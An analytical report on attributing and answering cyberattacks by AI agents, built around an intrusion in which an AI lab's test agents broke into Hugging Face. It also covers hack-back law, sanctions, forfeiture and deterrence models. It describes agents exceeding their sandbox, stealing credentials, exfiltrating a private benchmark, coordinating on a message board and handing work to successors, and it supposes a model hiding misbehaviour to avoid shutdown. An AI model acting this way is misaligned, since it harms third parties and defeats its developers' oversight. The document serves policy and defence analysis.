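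### What changes when the attacker is an AI

OpenAI identified its models as the intruders five days after Hugging Face disclosed the July 2026 attack, faster than any government in the table. This is only weak evidence that companies are better at attribution, because OpenAI had the decisive records and chose to come forward. A developer that feared lawsuits or regulators might have kept quiet for reasons as political as a government's. Delay can also have a mundane cause. Anthropic, for example, did not review the transcripts of its own models' break-ins for months.

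Many of the methods that have worked against states would work less well against an AI acting alone. Rid and Buchanan describe how CrowdStrike traced a hacker's alias to a Chinese army unit partly through his online photo album, which included pictures of his office. An AI agent has no photo album, and there may be no officer who ordered the attack and could be overheard discussing it on the phone. The agent's language and working hours may reveal nothing, and its habits may change when someone updates the model or rewrites its instructions. But agents that work together have to communicate, and investigators who find a message board like the one OpenAI's agents used may learn more from it than from an intercepted call.

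Reasoning about who benefits could mislead analysts. If a stray agent from a laboratory's test had damaged Polish power plants in December 2025, they would have had good reasons to suspect Russia, and the political context would have made them more confident.

An agent might also create a false flag by accident. A model that has learned from published analyses of Lazarus malware could write similar code without anyone intending to frame North Korea. Kaspersky exposed the forged header because it did not match the rest of the program. A program that an agent wrote from scratch in the same style might have no such mismatch.

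Investigators would then depend more on records of who supplied the model and the computing power. An intelligence agency can keep its intercepts for years while ministers decide whether to speak publicly, but a hosting company may delete its logs within months. Investigators must therefore get those logs preserved in the first few days, when they may not yet know whether the attacker is a state, a criminal or an AI agent that nobody meant to release.

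## Striking back at machines that belong to bystanders

Defenders often know which machine an attack is coming from long before they know who is responsible, and they may be tempted to attack that machine. *Cyber Offense*, an article about how far private organizations can go, describes a traditional "hack back" as a victim breaking into the attacker's systems in retaliation. But the machine in the victim's logs often belongs to someone else. Criminals and spies work through hijacked computers to hide their location and benefit from the good reputation of those computers' addresses. A stray AI agent owns no machines, so any machine it uses outside its operator's network belongs to somebody else.

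### What a counterattack would have hit in July

OpenAI says its models broke into four accounts on four outside services during the July intrusion, as Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. Suppose Hugging Face had decided on July 12 to strike back at every source it could find.

The most obvious target for a counterattack was the container on Modal from which the agents launched their attack. According to Modal's *a note on the hugging face agent incident*, it held a customer's application, which the customer had designed to compile and run code from anyone on the internet and had left open without a login. The agents took control of that container but did not affect Modal's platform or its other customers. This distinction is easy to miss, and Hugging Face amended its timeline two days after publishing it to make clear that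 nobody had hacked Modal. A defender who confused the container with the platform when striking back could have disrupted many companies that had nothing to do with the intrusion.

Destroying only the right container would have cost the agents their base, but probably not for long. OpenAI reports that on July 9 an agent posted on the agents' message board complete instructions for breaking into the application, so they could have broken in again as soon as the customer restarted the application. They were also used to starting over. According to Hugging Face's conclusions, reproduced in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, each short-lived environment began empty and the agent rebuilt its tools every time.

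The roughly 1,200 agents that METR and Redwood Research counted on the message board were running in separate sandboxes at OpenAI, so a strike on the Modal container would not have stopped any of them. Stopping one agent might also have achieved little, because the agent that created the message board passed its accumulated work to a successor when its computing budget was running out, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026).

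The container also had no direct network connection to Hugging Face's cluster at first. The agents attacked by submitting malicious datasets to the public site, and Hugging Face's servers then processed them. Late on July 12, the agents used a stolen key to join the container to Hugging Face's private network, and according to noze they could then reach 181 devices. Hugging Face could end that access by removing the container from its network, without doing anything to the container itself.

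Some requests came through a website-screenshot service. An agent put a small program into a web address and asked the service for a picture of the page. The service's browser ran the program, which fetched data from Hugging Face, and the agent read the data from the picture. Hugging Face's logs would presumably have shown the screenshot service's address. Knocking the service offline would have harmed its operator and users, and the agents could have looked for another relay.

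The agents kept tools and stolen data in a bystander's account on the platform that OpenAI calls Organization 1. On July 9, they uploaded their first files there, 45 minutes after finding the owner's leaked credentials. If Hugging Face had erased the account, stolen secrets would have been removed from public view there, but the agents had posted some of them on their message board. Hugging Face might also have destroyed the files that led OpenAI to contact it on July 20.

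The 14 exposed Hugging Face tokens traced back to ordinary users. Revoking the tokens was enough, and attacking the users' computers would not have affected the agents, which could use the tokens without access to those computers.

OpenAI's Artifactory machine was the only target whose loss would have seriously hampered the agents, because it was their main route to the internet. When OpenAI took an earlier installation offline on July 5, the agents did not get back online until July 8, although OpenAI had paused the tests for part of that time. But Hugging Face could not have told from the hostname whether OpenAI was the attacker or another victim, and OpenAI might have mistaken a counterattack for the beginning of the incident, a risk that a phone call would have avoided.

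Hugging Face instead cut its own machines' network access and, according to ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026), had the launchpad shut down with the vendor's cooperation. If it had wiped the container, it could have lost the logs it used to reconstruct the attack.

### No-IP: a lawful seizure that went wrong

Defenders can harm bystanders without breaking into anything. No-IP gives customers a fixed name for a computer whose internet address keeps changing, so they can reach a home server or security camera from elsewhere. Criminals used the same service to control infected computers. *No-IP Domain System Users Return Online After Microsoft Takedown* (Lemos, 2014) reports that Microsoft wanted to stop them from using it to infect the computers of more than 7.4 million Windows users and steal their data.

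Microsoft had named two men and Vitalwerks, the company that runs No-IP, as suspects (Ben-Mayor, 2014, *Microsoft serves federal court order to take down No-IP domains*). On June 26, 2014, a court gave Microsoft temporary control of 23 No-IP domains (Krebs on Security, 2014). Microsoft had applied without notifying Vitalwerks, which therefore could not warn the judge about what might go wrong.

Microsoft planned to block more than 18,400 hostnames that it considered malicious and let other traffic through. In its filing, as quoted by a reader on the SANS Internet Storm Center site, Microsoft argued that Vitalwerks would "suffer no harm" because it had no known income from its free service. This argument covered only the company's revenue, not what its users might lose.

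The filtering failed after Microsoft took over the domains on June 30. No-IP's *Details on Microsoft Takeover* attributes the failure to misconfigured servers that could not handle the usual billions of queries a day. It reports that nearly 5 million hostnames stopped working and 1.8 million customer websites and devices became unreachable. The Register (2014) reports up to four million disabled systems. By No-IP's figures, Microsoft had listed 22,000 hostnames as abusive, so more than 200 others went down for each one listed. One customer who commented on No-IP's post used the service for cameras to check on his infirm mother, who lived alone.

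Microsoft agreed to give the domains back on July 2. No-IP regained 22 of them that day and the last on July 3, but Lemos reports that the last users took nearly a week to get back online. The two companies then reached a confidential settlement. According to the digital rights group EFF, Microsoft acknowledged that Vitalwerks had not knowingly been involved with the malicious names. EFF also agrees that the seizure took down two botnets, so Microsoft achieved its original aim.

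No-IP argues that an email or phone call would have been enough, and says that only a fraction of the 22,000 hostnames were still active. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, and Microsoft may have feared that a warning would reach the criminals. Still, knowing the suspects' names did not protect No-IP's customers. Microsoft needed to know how much legitimate traffic the domains carried and to test whether its own servers could handle it.

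### The case for and against hacking back

Supporters of private hack back argue that it would deter attackers, who now have little to fear from their victims. Deterrence might work against a criminal who can lose servers or money. The argument is much less convincing when the attacker is a stray agent trying to pass a test, particularly if the victim strikes a machine that neither the agent nor its operator owns.

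They also argue that victims could recover or delete stolen data. In the July intrusion, the agents encrypted a private benchmark archive, split it into five parts and uploaded them to a public dataset. The agents copied another private file to the Modal container and then to OpenAI's research environment. Hugging Face would have had to find every copy, and could never have been sure it had found them all.

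Supporters' best argument for striking back at an AI attacker is speed. A court or police force would struggle to keep up with agents that gained control of several Hugging Face clusters in less than 13 hours. But a victim acting quickly has less time to find out whose machine it is about to attack. Hugging Face ended the intrusion by disconnecting its own machines, which it could do without anyone's permission.

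Opponents worry most about misidentifying the attacker, and in the July case almost every visible source would have been the wrong target. They also warn that a counterattack can destroy evidence, which could have happened in both the Modal container and the storage account.

Their third concern is escalation. The owner of a hijacked server may see only the counterattack. If that owner also believes in hacking back, two victims could fight each other, and automated defenses could start the fight before anyone at either company knew. A counterattack can also do more damage than the attack. Hugging Face's Adrien Carreira, whom Forlini quotes, said the agent issued every destructive cloud command with a setting that only simulates the result.

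Opponents of striking back have the stronger case, at least for machines the victim doesn't own. A victim can usually protect itself faster by acting on its own network, where it knows what each machine does and can repair its mistakes.

### What American and Japanese law allow

The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits unauthorized access and has no exception for victims who hack back. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) ask whether a company could be liable under the act when an autonomous agent breaks into a system. Intent is clearer when a person decides to launch a counterattack. The Justice Department advises victims not to hack back, partly because attackers often work from the compromised computers of other victims.

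Representative Tom Graves introduced the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act in 2017 and 2019, but Congress did not pass it. The bill would have protected a victim from prosecution for entering an attacker's computer to identify the attacker, interrupt the attack or monitor it. The victim would have had to notify the FBI first and could not have destroyed other people's data or recklessly caused injury. Bystanders could still have sued for damages.

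The bill also did not protect intrusive access to "intermediary" computers, which an attacker uses but doesn't own, so it would not have protected a defender who broke into the Modal container. But the defender would have had to recognize beforehand that the container was an intermediary, which is difficult during an attack.

In August 2025, Representative David Schweikert proposed reviving letters of marque, which once authorized private ships to attack a government's enemies. Under his bill, the President could commission private operators to act against foreign criminal enterprises involved in cybercrime. Operators would have to post a bond, and the President would first have to determine who the target was. The bill therefore requires strategic attribution, so nobody could have used it against the unidentified intruder at Hugging Face.

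The White House's cyber strategy of March 2026 promises incentives for companies to identify and disrupt adversaries' networks. But a strategy document can't override the hacking law, so companies still need the owner's consent or a legal order to act on someone else's machine.

Japan allows its government, but not private companies, to disable attacking servers. Under legislation that parliament passed in May 2025, the police can disable a server that someone is using in an attack, or order its administrator to act, if serious harm is otherwise likely. The armed forces can step in against especially serious and organized attacks. These powers took effect in the autumn of 2026, and the government is due to have the whole system in place in 2027.

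An independent commission must normally approve an operation in advance, although the police can act first in an emergency and report afterwards. The police must consult the foreign minister before acting against a server abroad. The legislation also allows the government to analyze internet traffic for signs of attacks, but only technical data such as addresses, not the content of messages.

The Japanese police need to establish the danger and the server's part in it, but not the culprit's identity. This makes the Japanese approach better suited to an attack by an unidentified AI than Schweikert's proposal. It is likely to be weakest when several customers share a foreign server, because neither the police nor the commission may know what else is running on it.

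### What to know before acting on someone else's machine

Defenders can ask the owner or host to act, observe what the attacker is doing, disable the machine, or destroy what is on it. The more an action could harm the owner, the more defenders need to know before taking it.

| Action | The machine's role | Its owner | What else runs on it | Whether disabling it stops the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
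| Ask the owner or host | Some evidence that the attack uses it | A contact at the host is enough | The host can check | Not needed |
| Observe | Where the attacker's traffic or files appear | Needed for permission, unless the material is public | Whether bystanders' private data is exposed | Not needed |
| Disable | That the attack is using it now | Needed for consent, unless a court or agency can authorize the action | Every service that would stop | Needed, with an estimate of how soon the attacker could replace it |
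| Destroy | That the attack depends on what is on it | Needed, as for disabling | That no legitimate data or unsaved evidence would be lost | Needed, with a reason why disconnecting it isn't enough |

The best first step is usually to ask the machine's owner for help. If the owner might be the attacker, defenders can instead ask the hosting company, which can pause one container and leave the others running. If the company doesn't answer, defenders can block the machine from their own network while they seek a court order or help from the authorities.

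Observing doesn't always require access to anyone's machine. Swarm traces pieced together the agents' programs from shortened links that anyone could open. The researchers told Hugging Face about their findings on September 21 and OpenAI three days later, and removed credentials and personal information before publishing. The password to the Organization 1 account was also public, but a defender would still have needed the owner's permission to log in.

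Before disabling a machine, defenders should compare the owner's loss with the attacker's. The agents took 45 minutes to start using the storage account after they found its credentials. If they could have replaced it as quickly, and its owner needed two days to restore it, disabling the account would have disrupted the owner's work for 64 times as long as the agents'. Disabling a machine may still be worthwhile if it is the attacker's only route to the victims, even though the owner is innocent.

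Destroying data on a bystander's machine is much harder to justify, because disconnecting the machine usually stops its part in the attack just as well. Disconnecting it also preserves its files, so investigators can examine them and the owner can get them back.

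## Sanctions, prosecution, seizure and retaliation

Disconnecting a hijacked machine does very little harm to whoever was behind the attack. Governments can punish the attacker in several ways, most of which require knowing who it is. They can also seize property or avert a danger without knowing that.

| Response | Whom or what it must identify | Who must accept the case | What it achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
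| Sanctions | A person or organization | The officials who draw up the list, and a court if the target sues | Freezes assets, restricts travel and makes it illegal to pay the target |
| Prosecution | A defendant | A judge or grand jury, then a trial court | Prison or a fine, if the police can reach the defendant |
| Countermeasures | A responsible state | No court in advance, but perhaps one afterwards | Pressure on that state to stop |
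| Action under necessity | A grave danger and the only way to avert it | The same | Averts the danger |
| Civil forfeiture | Property with a link to a crime | A judge | Takes the property |
| "John Doe" order | A domain, server or account | A judge | Cuts off the attacker's infrastructure and may reveal who rented it |

### Sanctions

Banks and companies check their customers against sanctions lists, so each entry has to identify someone they could recognize. Under the EU's 2019 cyber sanctions rules, member governments must agree unanimously to list a person or organization. The listing freezes the target's assets in the EU and forbids anyone there to send it money. The governments must give reasons, which the target can challenge in court.

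Governments don't have to blame a state before imposing sanctions. In July 2020, the EU sanctioned Chosun Expo, a North Korean company, for supporting WannaCry and other cyberattacks. The governments needed evidence tying the company to the attacks, but the EU's rules treat sanctioning a company as separate from accusing a country. Even so, the sanctions came more than three years after the WannaCry worm.

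Sanctions don't have to target the attacker either. In February 2025, the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Zservers, a Russian hosting company, for supplying servers to users of the LockBit ransomware. A government facing an AI agent with an unknown owner might similarly sanction a host that knowingly kept the agent running. It would need evidence of what the host had done, but not of who had built the agent.

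Sanctions work less well against software that nobody owns. In August 2022, the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that mixes cryptocurrency to hide its origin. Part of the service ran as blockchain programs that nobody could change or switch off. In November 2024, a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury had no power to block these programs, because nobody could own them and they were therefore not property. The Treasury lifted the sanctions four months later. A rogue AI without an owner could raise a similar problem, although the servers it ran on would still belong to somebody.

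### Prosecution

A criminal court can't try a case without a defendant. American federal rules let a judge issue an arrest warrant for someone whose name is unknown, but the warrant must describe that person with reasonable certainty. A description like "whoever runs this agent" would hardly be enough. The police can search for evidence before they have a suspect, because a search warrant has to identify a place but doesn't have to name a suspect.

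The WannaCry case shows that charging a person is much harder than blaming a country. In June 2018, six months after the US government blamed North Korea, prosecutors filed a complaint against a programmer, Park Jin Hyok. In a 179-page affidavit, the FBI linked accounts under an alias used by the hackers with accounts Park used for work at Chosun Expo. To convict him, prosecutors would still have to persuade a jury that Park himself took part, rather than a colleague who shared the accounts.

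They have never had the chance, because Park is out of their reach and North Korea denies that he exists. The Treasury sanctioned Park and Chosun Expo the same day prosecutors made the complaint public in September 2018, which required neither a jury's agreement nor Park's arrest.

Prosecutors may know whose system a rogue AI was and still have no case. The main American hacking law punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorization. After OpenAI came forward in July, a prosecutor would still have needed evidence that someone had meant the agents to break into Hugging Face, or had at least known they were doing it.

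### Seizure without a culprit

American law lets the government seize property connected to a crime without identifying the criminal. In civil forfeiture, the government brings its case against the property itself, so cases have names such as *United States v. Approximately 64,695 Pounds of Shark Fins*. The government must prove that the property came from a crime or was used to help commit one. Anyone who claims to own the property can contest the case.

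In May 2021, Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, paid a ransom of about 75 bitcoins to a group called DarkSide. A month later the FBI seized 63.7 of them, then worth about $2.3 million. Bitcoin payments appear on a public ledger, so investigators could follow the money from address to address until it reached one whose private key the FBI had. They had to give a judge good reason to believe that the coins at that address came from the extortion, but they did not have to identify who controlled it.

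Forfeiture can harm bystanders. Innocent owners can get their property back, but American law generally requires them to prove their innocence, which may cost more than an old server is worth.

Civil forfeiture is possible without knowing who committed the crime, but there must have been a crime, and most crimes require a guilty state of mind. If an autonomous AI agent stole cryptocurrency and no person had intended it or known about it, the government might struggle to identify an offense that justifies forfeiture. The victim could still sue to recover the cryptocurrency.

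Private companies can also act before they know the culprit by suing unidentified "John Doe" defendants, as Microsoft did against Storm-2139. Microsoft had used the method in February 2010 against Waledac, a network of infected computers that sent spam. It sued 27 unnamed defendants in Virginia, where the .com registry operator, Verisign, is based. A judge ordered Verisign to cut off 277 domains.

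Microsoft had to show that the domains were used to control the network, that it would probably win its case, and that waiting would cause damage a later payment could not repair. It also had to explain why the judge should act without hearing the other side, and it argued that a warning would let the operators move to new domains. This procedure is dangerous because bystanders may have nobody in court to speak for them, as happened when Microsoft seized No-IP's domains.

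A John Doe order works because a registry or hosting company obeys it, so it should work just as well if the intruder turns out to be an AI. It can't, however, make an unknown defendant pay damages. In the invented freight case, a John Doe suit could have produced the order that made the hosting company identify its customer.

### Countermeasures and necessity

Governments that want to act against a foreign attacker outside their own courts need a justification under international law. Under the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, a state may take countermeasures only against the state responsible for the original wrong. A government that targets the wrong country itself breaks international law, even if the mistake was honest.

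A state can plead necessity even if no one has done wrong. The plea can excuse an otherwise unlawful act if that act is the only way to protect one of the state's essential interests from a grave and imminent danger. A state can therefore invoke it when it doesn't know who launched an attack, or when the attacker is a rogue AI agent.

Suppose an agent on a foreign server is disabling a country's hospital computers, and neither the host nor the local authorities respond. The government could plead necessity to justify disabling the server, unless it could protect the hospitals by blocking the server's traffic instead. The plea would also fail if the same server dispatched the other country's ambulances, because the act must not seriously harm another state's essential interests. The government would have to stop once the hospitals were safe, since necessity never justifies punishment.

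Diplomats have milder options. The EU adopted guidelines for joint diplomatic responses to cyberattacks in 2017 and revised them in 2023. Under the 2017 text, not all of the measures require attribution, and governments can choose measures according to how certain they are. Without naming anyone, governments can express concern in a public statement, help a victim improve its defenses, or ask a country for help with an attack that passes through its territory. The guidelines also include sanctions, but those require a named target.

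### Whom a threat can deter

The threat of punishment deters someone who knows about it, expects to be caught and has something to lose. A ransomware gang's leader may meet all three conditions. A stray AI agent may have no bank account to freeze and no travel to restrict. OpenAI's agents were trying to do well on a test, and being put on a sanctions list would not have affected that goal.

A capable model might well predict that its developer would shut it down if it misbehaved, but it could respond by hiding the misbehavior instead of stopping. Its response depends largely on how the developer trained it, so a government that wants to change the behavior of such systems has to pressure people. Developers decide how to train and test a model, operators decide what task to give it, and hosts decide whose programs to run.

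Since January 1, 2026, California law has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in their defense in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes how senators from both parties are pushing to make the makers and users of advanced models civilly and criminally liable.

A stricter proposal would make developers pay for the harm their systems cause even if they took every reasonable precaution. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction*, warns that this might not work and could curtail open-source AI. The developer of an open-weight model would be liable for copies that it can't monitor or withdraw. Kahn also thinks that strict liability could push AI companies into their customers' lines of business, presumably because a company that had to pay for its customers' mistakes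 would prefer to do the work itself.

### What followed the July disclosures

OpenAI and Anthropic had already identified their own models as the source of the 2026 intrusions by the time regulators acted. The regulators have instead had to establish what the companies knew, what precautions they took and what they told the public.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, began investigating Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer. Its spokesperson confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed both companies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Each company received 50 pages of demands covering security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, as Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. On October 26, the agency also demanded testimony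 from Anthropic executives. It had announced no case against either company by early December.

The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices, but this addresses the problem only indirectly, because Hugging Face was not really a deceived customer when the agents broke in. The agency would have a clearer case if a company had promised users safeguards that it didn't have.

The European Commission's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. As of December 6, the Commission was still assessing the replies. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January.

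The AI Act, the EU's main AI law, allows fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales, but it exempts research. Some lawyers doubt that it applies here because both companies' models broke out during tests. The Commission may argue that the companies didn't properly assess the risks of their internal research. If that argument fails, the EU won't be able to fine them under the Act, even though it knows whose models broke out.

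California sued OpenAI on November 16 for unfair competition and creating a public nuisance. The state also lists earlier cases involving the software repository RubyGems and the Wikimedia Foundation (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). OpenAI has warned dozens of other organizations that its agents entered their systems. The company replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory has found (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

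The state is asking for up to $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, along with court orders and the surrender of profits. The total penalty depends on how a court counts violations. If it counted each of about 80 incidents once, penalties could reach $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500), too little to worry a large AI company. Counting every user OpenAI had misled could produce a far larger sum. Under the EU's rules, a company with $20 billion in yearly sales could be fined $600 million. In California, the court orders may matter more than the penalties, because a judge could require OpenAI to change how it tests its models.

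A private group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, had already sued OpenAI on September 29. It argues that the company is responsible for its agents' conduct, according to Lotz's *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (2026). The group relies on California's computer crime law, which covers anyone who "knowingly" causes unauthorized access, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). California bars OpenAI from blaming the AI's autonomy in its defense, but the group must still prove that OpenAI knowingly caused the access. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

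### Penalties for coming forward

These consequences could discourage the next company from coming forward. Neither of the victims Anthropic reached had noticed the intrusions by its models. If Anthropic had not searched its own records, the FTC would have had much less to ask about. A less scrupulous laboratory might therefore decide not to review its old transcripts.

American law gives such a laboratory little reason to reconsider. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, found no broad duty on developers to tell the public about dangerous model behavior that hasn't yet caused concrete harm.

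Staying silent is also risky. Hugging Face's investigation had found the hostname of an OpenAI machine, so OpenAI could not have counted on remaining anonymous. A company can also be accused of hiding incidents. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the state, OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents to investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27. A company that had published all of them would be harder to accuse of misleading people. But California got the higher number from OpenAI itself, so another company's lawyers might conclude that it is safer to disclose less.

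This reply is also weaker for Anthropic, whose victims might never have found out. The better answer is to require reports and treat prompt ones leniently. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that President Trump's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told laboratories in October to report incidents. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* adds that the task force has urged federal agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents. That advice doesn't bind California or private plaintiffs. Congress could go further, and Thallam (2026) suggests in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* that it set up a reporting system. He blames the recent failures on faulty test environments that years-old security standards could have prevented.

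Leniency for reporting an incident should probably not extend to the carelessness that led to it. Otherwise a laboratory could run a poorly contained test, report the incident and face no penalty. The report should also reach the victims at least as fast as it reaches the regulator, because victims need to revoke stolen credentials.

### When better attribution weakens deterrence

States can struggle to identify an attacker because several suspects may be capable of the same attack. Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* gives the example of Titan Rain, a series of intrusions into American networks in the early 2000s. Experts suspected the Chinese government, but the culprit could also have been Chinese civilians acting on their own or another country leaving false traces.

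*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models this situation as a game between one defender and several potential attackers. Each attacker weighs the gain from an attack against the risk of retaliation. The defender then sees a signal, which may point to the guilty party, to an innocent one or to nobody. The defender may retaliate against one or more suspects, but wants to hit only the guilty one.

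The defender's suspicion depends on how often each suspect attacks as well as on the evidence. With two suspects, A and B, and no false alarms, the calculation is:

probability that A is guilty = (a × p) ÷ (a × p + b × q)

Here a and b are how often A and B attack, and p and q are the shares of their attacks that produce the signal the defender has just seen. Suppose A and B each attack ten times a year, and half of each one's attacks leave the same ambiguous traces. The probability that A is guilty is then 5 ÷ (5 + 5) = 50%. If A doubles its attacks, its probability of guilt rises to 10 ÷ (10 + 5) = 67%, and B's falls to 33%, although B hasn't changed its behavior.

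B is now less likely to face retaliation, so it attacks more often. That makes A look slightly less guilty, which encourages A to attack more too. Baliga and colleagues find that this process still settles at a single equilibrium, but one attacker's aggression has made all of them more aggressive. Wolitzky warned in an interview with MIT News that North Korea and Iran could attack with impunity if the United States always retaliated first against Russia and China.

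The surprising result is that better attribution can make things worse. Suppose the defender retaliates only when it is at least 70% sure. Its analysts blame A for a set of attacks and are right 80% of the time, so it retaliates every time. Then they acquire a new test. In half of these cases the test confirms A's guilt, raising the probability to 99%. In the other half it doesn't, and the probability drops to 61%. (The average is still 80%.)

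The defender now retaliates only in the confirmed half of cases, and it almost never hits an innocent party. But those cases include only about 62% (0.5 × 0.99 ÷ 0.80) of the attacks that A carried out. Before the test, A could expect punishment for every attack in this set. Now it escapes punishment for about 38% of them, so it has more reason to attack.

Detecting more attacks can backfire in a similar way. Suppose ten known attacks look like A's work, and A was behind eight of them. A new sensor reveals six more attacks with the same traces, one by A and five by B. A's share falls from 80% to 9 ÷ 16 = 56%, so the defender is no longer sure enough to retaliate against A, and it isn't sure enough to retaliate against B either.

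In the model, the defender reliably benefits from reducing false alarms, or from detecting more attacks without making the culprits harder to tell apart. Missing an attack can be better for deterrence than blaming the wrong party.

The defender could also announce in advance that it will retaliate on weaker evidence, so that A no longer benefits from the new test. But in the example, that means retaliating after the unconfirmed findings, which are wrong 39% of the time. Baliga and colleagues find that advance commitments improve deterrence, but the defender shouldn't always promise more retaliation after every signal. A gains less by holding back if it expects to be hit for B's attacks anyway.

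The threat also has to reach the attacker. *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2022) models a game in which a defender can signal its ability to retaliate but can't attribute attacks perfectly. In some outcomes the signals deter the attacker, but they can't do so if nobody on the attacking side is paying attention to them.

Neither model includes stray AI agents, but their effect on the first is easy to see. In the earlier example, two states each produce five ambiguous attacks a year. If agents that have escaped from tests add ten more, the probability that a given state is responsible for the next attack drops from 50% to 25%. Both states are then safer from retaliation, and each has a reason to make its attacks look like laboratory accidents. The defender can't deter the agents, but regulators can press developers to contain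 them better. Fewer accidents would make each state a likelier suspect again, and therefore easier to deter.

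## Choosing a national response while the attacker is unknown

A government under severe attack has to respond before it knows whom to deter or punish. RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise put people in that position. Smith and colleagues ran it four times over two months, starting in spring 2025, and published the results in October.

### The Robot Insurgency exercise

Each run was a two-hour role-play of a National Security Council meeting, with a facilitator as National Security Advisor. The scenario opens with a cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and similar attacks occur around the world. Nobody can say who is responsible. A week later, the participants learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attacks. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and are taking control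 of factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

The participants cared who the culprit was because the responses they preferred for each suspect were incompatible. If China had done it, they would treat the attack as an act of war and move quickly to preempt China elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, they might want a broad international coalition that included China. If a rogue AI had done it, they would need China's help immediately to lock down networks and stop the agents from spreading. The United States could hardly mobilize against China while asking for its help.

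The order of these steps matters too. A government that first asks China for help can still mobilize later, although it will have lost time and may have revealed to an attacker which networks are weak. If it mobilizes first, China may refuse to cooperate.

The participants also identified three responses that they thought right whoever was responsible:

- Strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure and of military assets such as command and communications systems.
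- Isolate data centers that the attacker may have compromised.
- Plan how to neutralize dangerous robots, drones and autonomous vehicles.

The participants called these options "no-regret," which slightly overstates the case. Knowing the culprit wouldn't change the decision, but isolating a data center still cuts off its customers. The participants also lacked much of the technical knowledge they needed. They didn't know which infrastructure was most vulnerable, so they relied on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. They doubted that the government could shut down robots and vehicles on a large scale, partly because it would need help from the manufacturers, some of which are abroad.

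Once they knew the attacker was an AI, they wanted ways to strike back, from isolating a single data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which Vermeer considers a doubtful option. They also wanted a back channel to China, set up before any crisis. This would be useful whoever was responsible, because even a government that suspected China would want to avoid starting a war by mistake.

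### What a scripted crisis can show

The 50 participants in the four runs were 17 current or former government officials and 33 analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One group of 12 had a single official and nine junior analysts. Notetakers recorded the discussions, but nobody compared groups that knew the culprit with groups that didn't. The exercise is therefore weak evidence of what a real government would do, though it is good evidence that the responses conflict, since participants could work that out by reasoning.

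The script also made attribution unusually easy. The participants got a definite answer after a week. No government in the cases from Sony to Romania formally named the attacker that quickly. The main suspects they discussed did not include an American company testing its own model, which was the culprit in the attack described in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026). The participants did ask for a reliable way to find an agent's owner and to tell an accident from a deliberate attack.

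In *The Day After 2*, Lawson (2026) is skeptical of such exercises in general. RAND has run "day after" exercises since the 1990s, and one published in 1996 featured devastating Iranian cyberattacks on the United States and Iran's neighbors. Lawson wrote in October 2026 that cyberattacks had so far been the least effective of Iran's responses in its war with the United States. He is right that a frightening scenario isn't evidence that the disaster is likely, but the conflict between confronting China and working with it would exist even if such an attack were very improbable.

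### How uncertainty slowed the response in the CSIS games

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research organization, has run three similar games without a rogue AI. *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War* (Harding, Dickson and Pusztaszeri, 2025) describes the games, in which each group faced a different attack and had a different level of certainty about the attacker. At the end, CSIS asked the groups whether the United States was at war.

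| Suspect | Attack | Evidence about the attacker | "Are we at war?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Winter blackouts, with a few indirect deaths | Two security companies disagreed, and the NSA had no answer yet | 6 yes, 4 no |
| China | Poisoned drinking water in Chicago, during a blockade of Taiwan | Intelligence agencies blamed a group based in China, with low confidence | 9 yes, 2 no |
| Iran | A breach of the Hoover Dam that killed thousands | Intelligence agencies blamed Iran's Revolutionary Guard, with high confidence | 8 yes, 1 no |

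Harding and colleagues found that greater uncertainty about whether a government was responsible led to "slower, more tentative responses". In the Russia game, some participants would have accused Moscow immediately, while others asked how they could justify the use of force to allies. In the Iran game, participants called for military strikes right away.

Certainty can't explain all of this difference, because the Iranian attack was also by far the deadliest and Iran was the weakest opponent. The researchers want to run another 30 to 40 games to separate these factors.

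Waiting may also have done less harm than the participants feared. Those playing the intelligence chiefs told the Russia group that a cyber counterattack would take weeks to prepare, and investigators could have searched for the culprit in the meantime.

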